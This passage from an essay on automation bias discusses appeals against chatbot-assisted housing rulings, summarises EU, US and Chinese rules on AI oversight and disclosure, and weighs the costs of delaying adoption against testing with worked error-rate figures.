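An appeal lets a tenant report something that neither the chatbot nor the clerk could have known, for example that she paid her last month's rent in cash and has the receipt. The person who hears the appeal should be able to change the outcome, and should read her account before seeing the chatbot's draft.

Green objects that appeals put the burden on people whom a wrong decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know how to complain or can't wait for a correction. If 45 tenants receive a wrong ruling, one in five appeals and two-thirds of those appeals succeed, the office corrects only six of the 45 rulings. Appeals therefore can't make up for a bad system, but they still help those six tenants and reveal errors that deliberately planted errors can't represent. The office should count successful appeals by cause and look for other tenants who had the same problem but didn't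 complain.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed some of its main duties. The table lists the rules most directly related to over-trust.

| Rule | Date | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and justice; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias |
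| AI Act, Article 4 | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Providers, and organisations that use AI, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on the market | Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and generated content must carry a machine-readable mark |
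| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 22 | May 2018 | People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |
| California, dismissals | Adopted in 2026 | Employers may not leave a decision to fire someone to AI alone |
| China, human-like services | 15 July 2026 | The December 2025 draft called for reminders that the user is talking to AI, a prompt after two hours of continuous use, and help for users who show signs of dependence |
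| New York, companion chatbots | November 2025 | Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI where someone could be misled, have a procedure for suicidal users, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break |

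Article 14 is unusual because it names automation bias. But it requires only that reviewers can remain aware of the bias, and a clerk who is aware of it can still approve a wrong deadline. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which generally include software for ranking job applicants but not an ordinary chatbot that a patient asks about his tablets. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system counts as high-risk. But like Dennett's proposed ban on "counterfeit people", these duties do little for users who know they are talking to a machine and still trust it too much.

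The original Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new version, they don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual, which makes the rule easier to comply with but harder to enforce. The change may matter little for over-trust, since people who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly were, if anything, worse at judging how well they had done with its help.

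Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rule on dismissals depend on the word "solely" or "alone", so an employer could comply on paper by having a manager click "approve" on a list of 50 names. European regulators have tried to close this gap by insisting that a person's involvement be more than token. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning could, in principle, apply to a chatbot whose recommendation a manager always follows. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

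None of the rules in the table requires an organisation to measure how many of the chatbot's errors its reviewers catch, or how many good answers they reject. Green made a similar complaint in 2021 after finding no policy that required officials to test people and the algorithm together before adopting the algorithm. An employer can have a trained manager, a notice on the screen and a signature on every decision, and still not know whether anyone would notice a wrong decision.

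### The case against heavy rules

Rules like these cost money, and large organisations can afford them more easily than small ones. The European Union gave this as a reason for the Omnibus, saying that strict literacy duties weighed most on smaller businesses. It also cited late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. A hospital can hire someone to plant errors and keep records, but a tenants' advice centre with one adviser might give up the chatbot, and its clients would then wait three weeks for an answer they could have had in a minute.

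Delay can also harm people. Suppose the housing office makes 1,000 rulings a month and gets 8% wrong, and a chatbot would reduce this to 5%. Each month of waiting means 30 more wrong rulings. A single absurd ruling by a chatbot might make the national news, but those 30 errors won't, so officials who fear blame have a reason to wait too long. Green's scheme leaves decisions to people unless the algorithm has been shown to work well, although he describes how biased and inconsistent people can be.

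Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the office learns from it. Suppose the office thinks there is a 90% chance that the chatbot would reduce the error rate by three percentage points and a 10% chance that it would raise it by three. Suppose also that nobody would ever notice the difference without a test. This table shows the average number of wrong rulings each policy prevents in the first year, out of 12,000 rulings.

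| Policy | Wrong rulings prevented |
|---|---|
| Adopt the chatbot at once, without a test | 288 |
| Test it on closed cases for a month, then adopt it if it helps | 297 |
| Spend six months on an approval process that includes the test | 162 |
| Never adopt it | 0 |

When the office is already this confident, a month of testing prevents only slightly more wrong rulings in the first year than immediate adoption. If the office were only 60% sure, the test would prevent 198 wrong rulings and immediate adoption only 72. The six-month process prevents fewer than the one-month test in both cases, because the office learns the same thing later. A six-month process without a test would be even worse.

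The calculation treats every wrong ruling as equally bad and reversible, which suits decisions about deposits better than decisions about surgery or prison sentences. A longer process can also give the public a say in whether they want a machine involved, which tests on closed cases can't settle. But these are reasons to be slow about only a few uses. The housing office could let its chatbot answer questions about opening hours this afternoon, start testing its draft letters next week, and leave judgments about bad faith to its staff.
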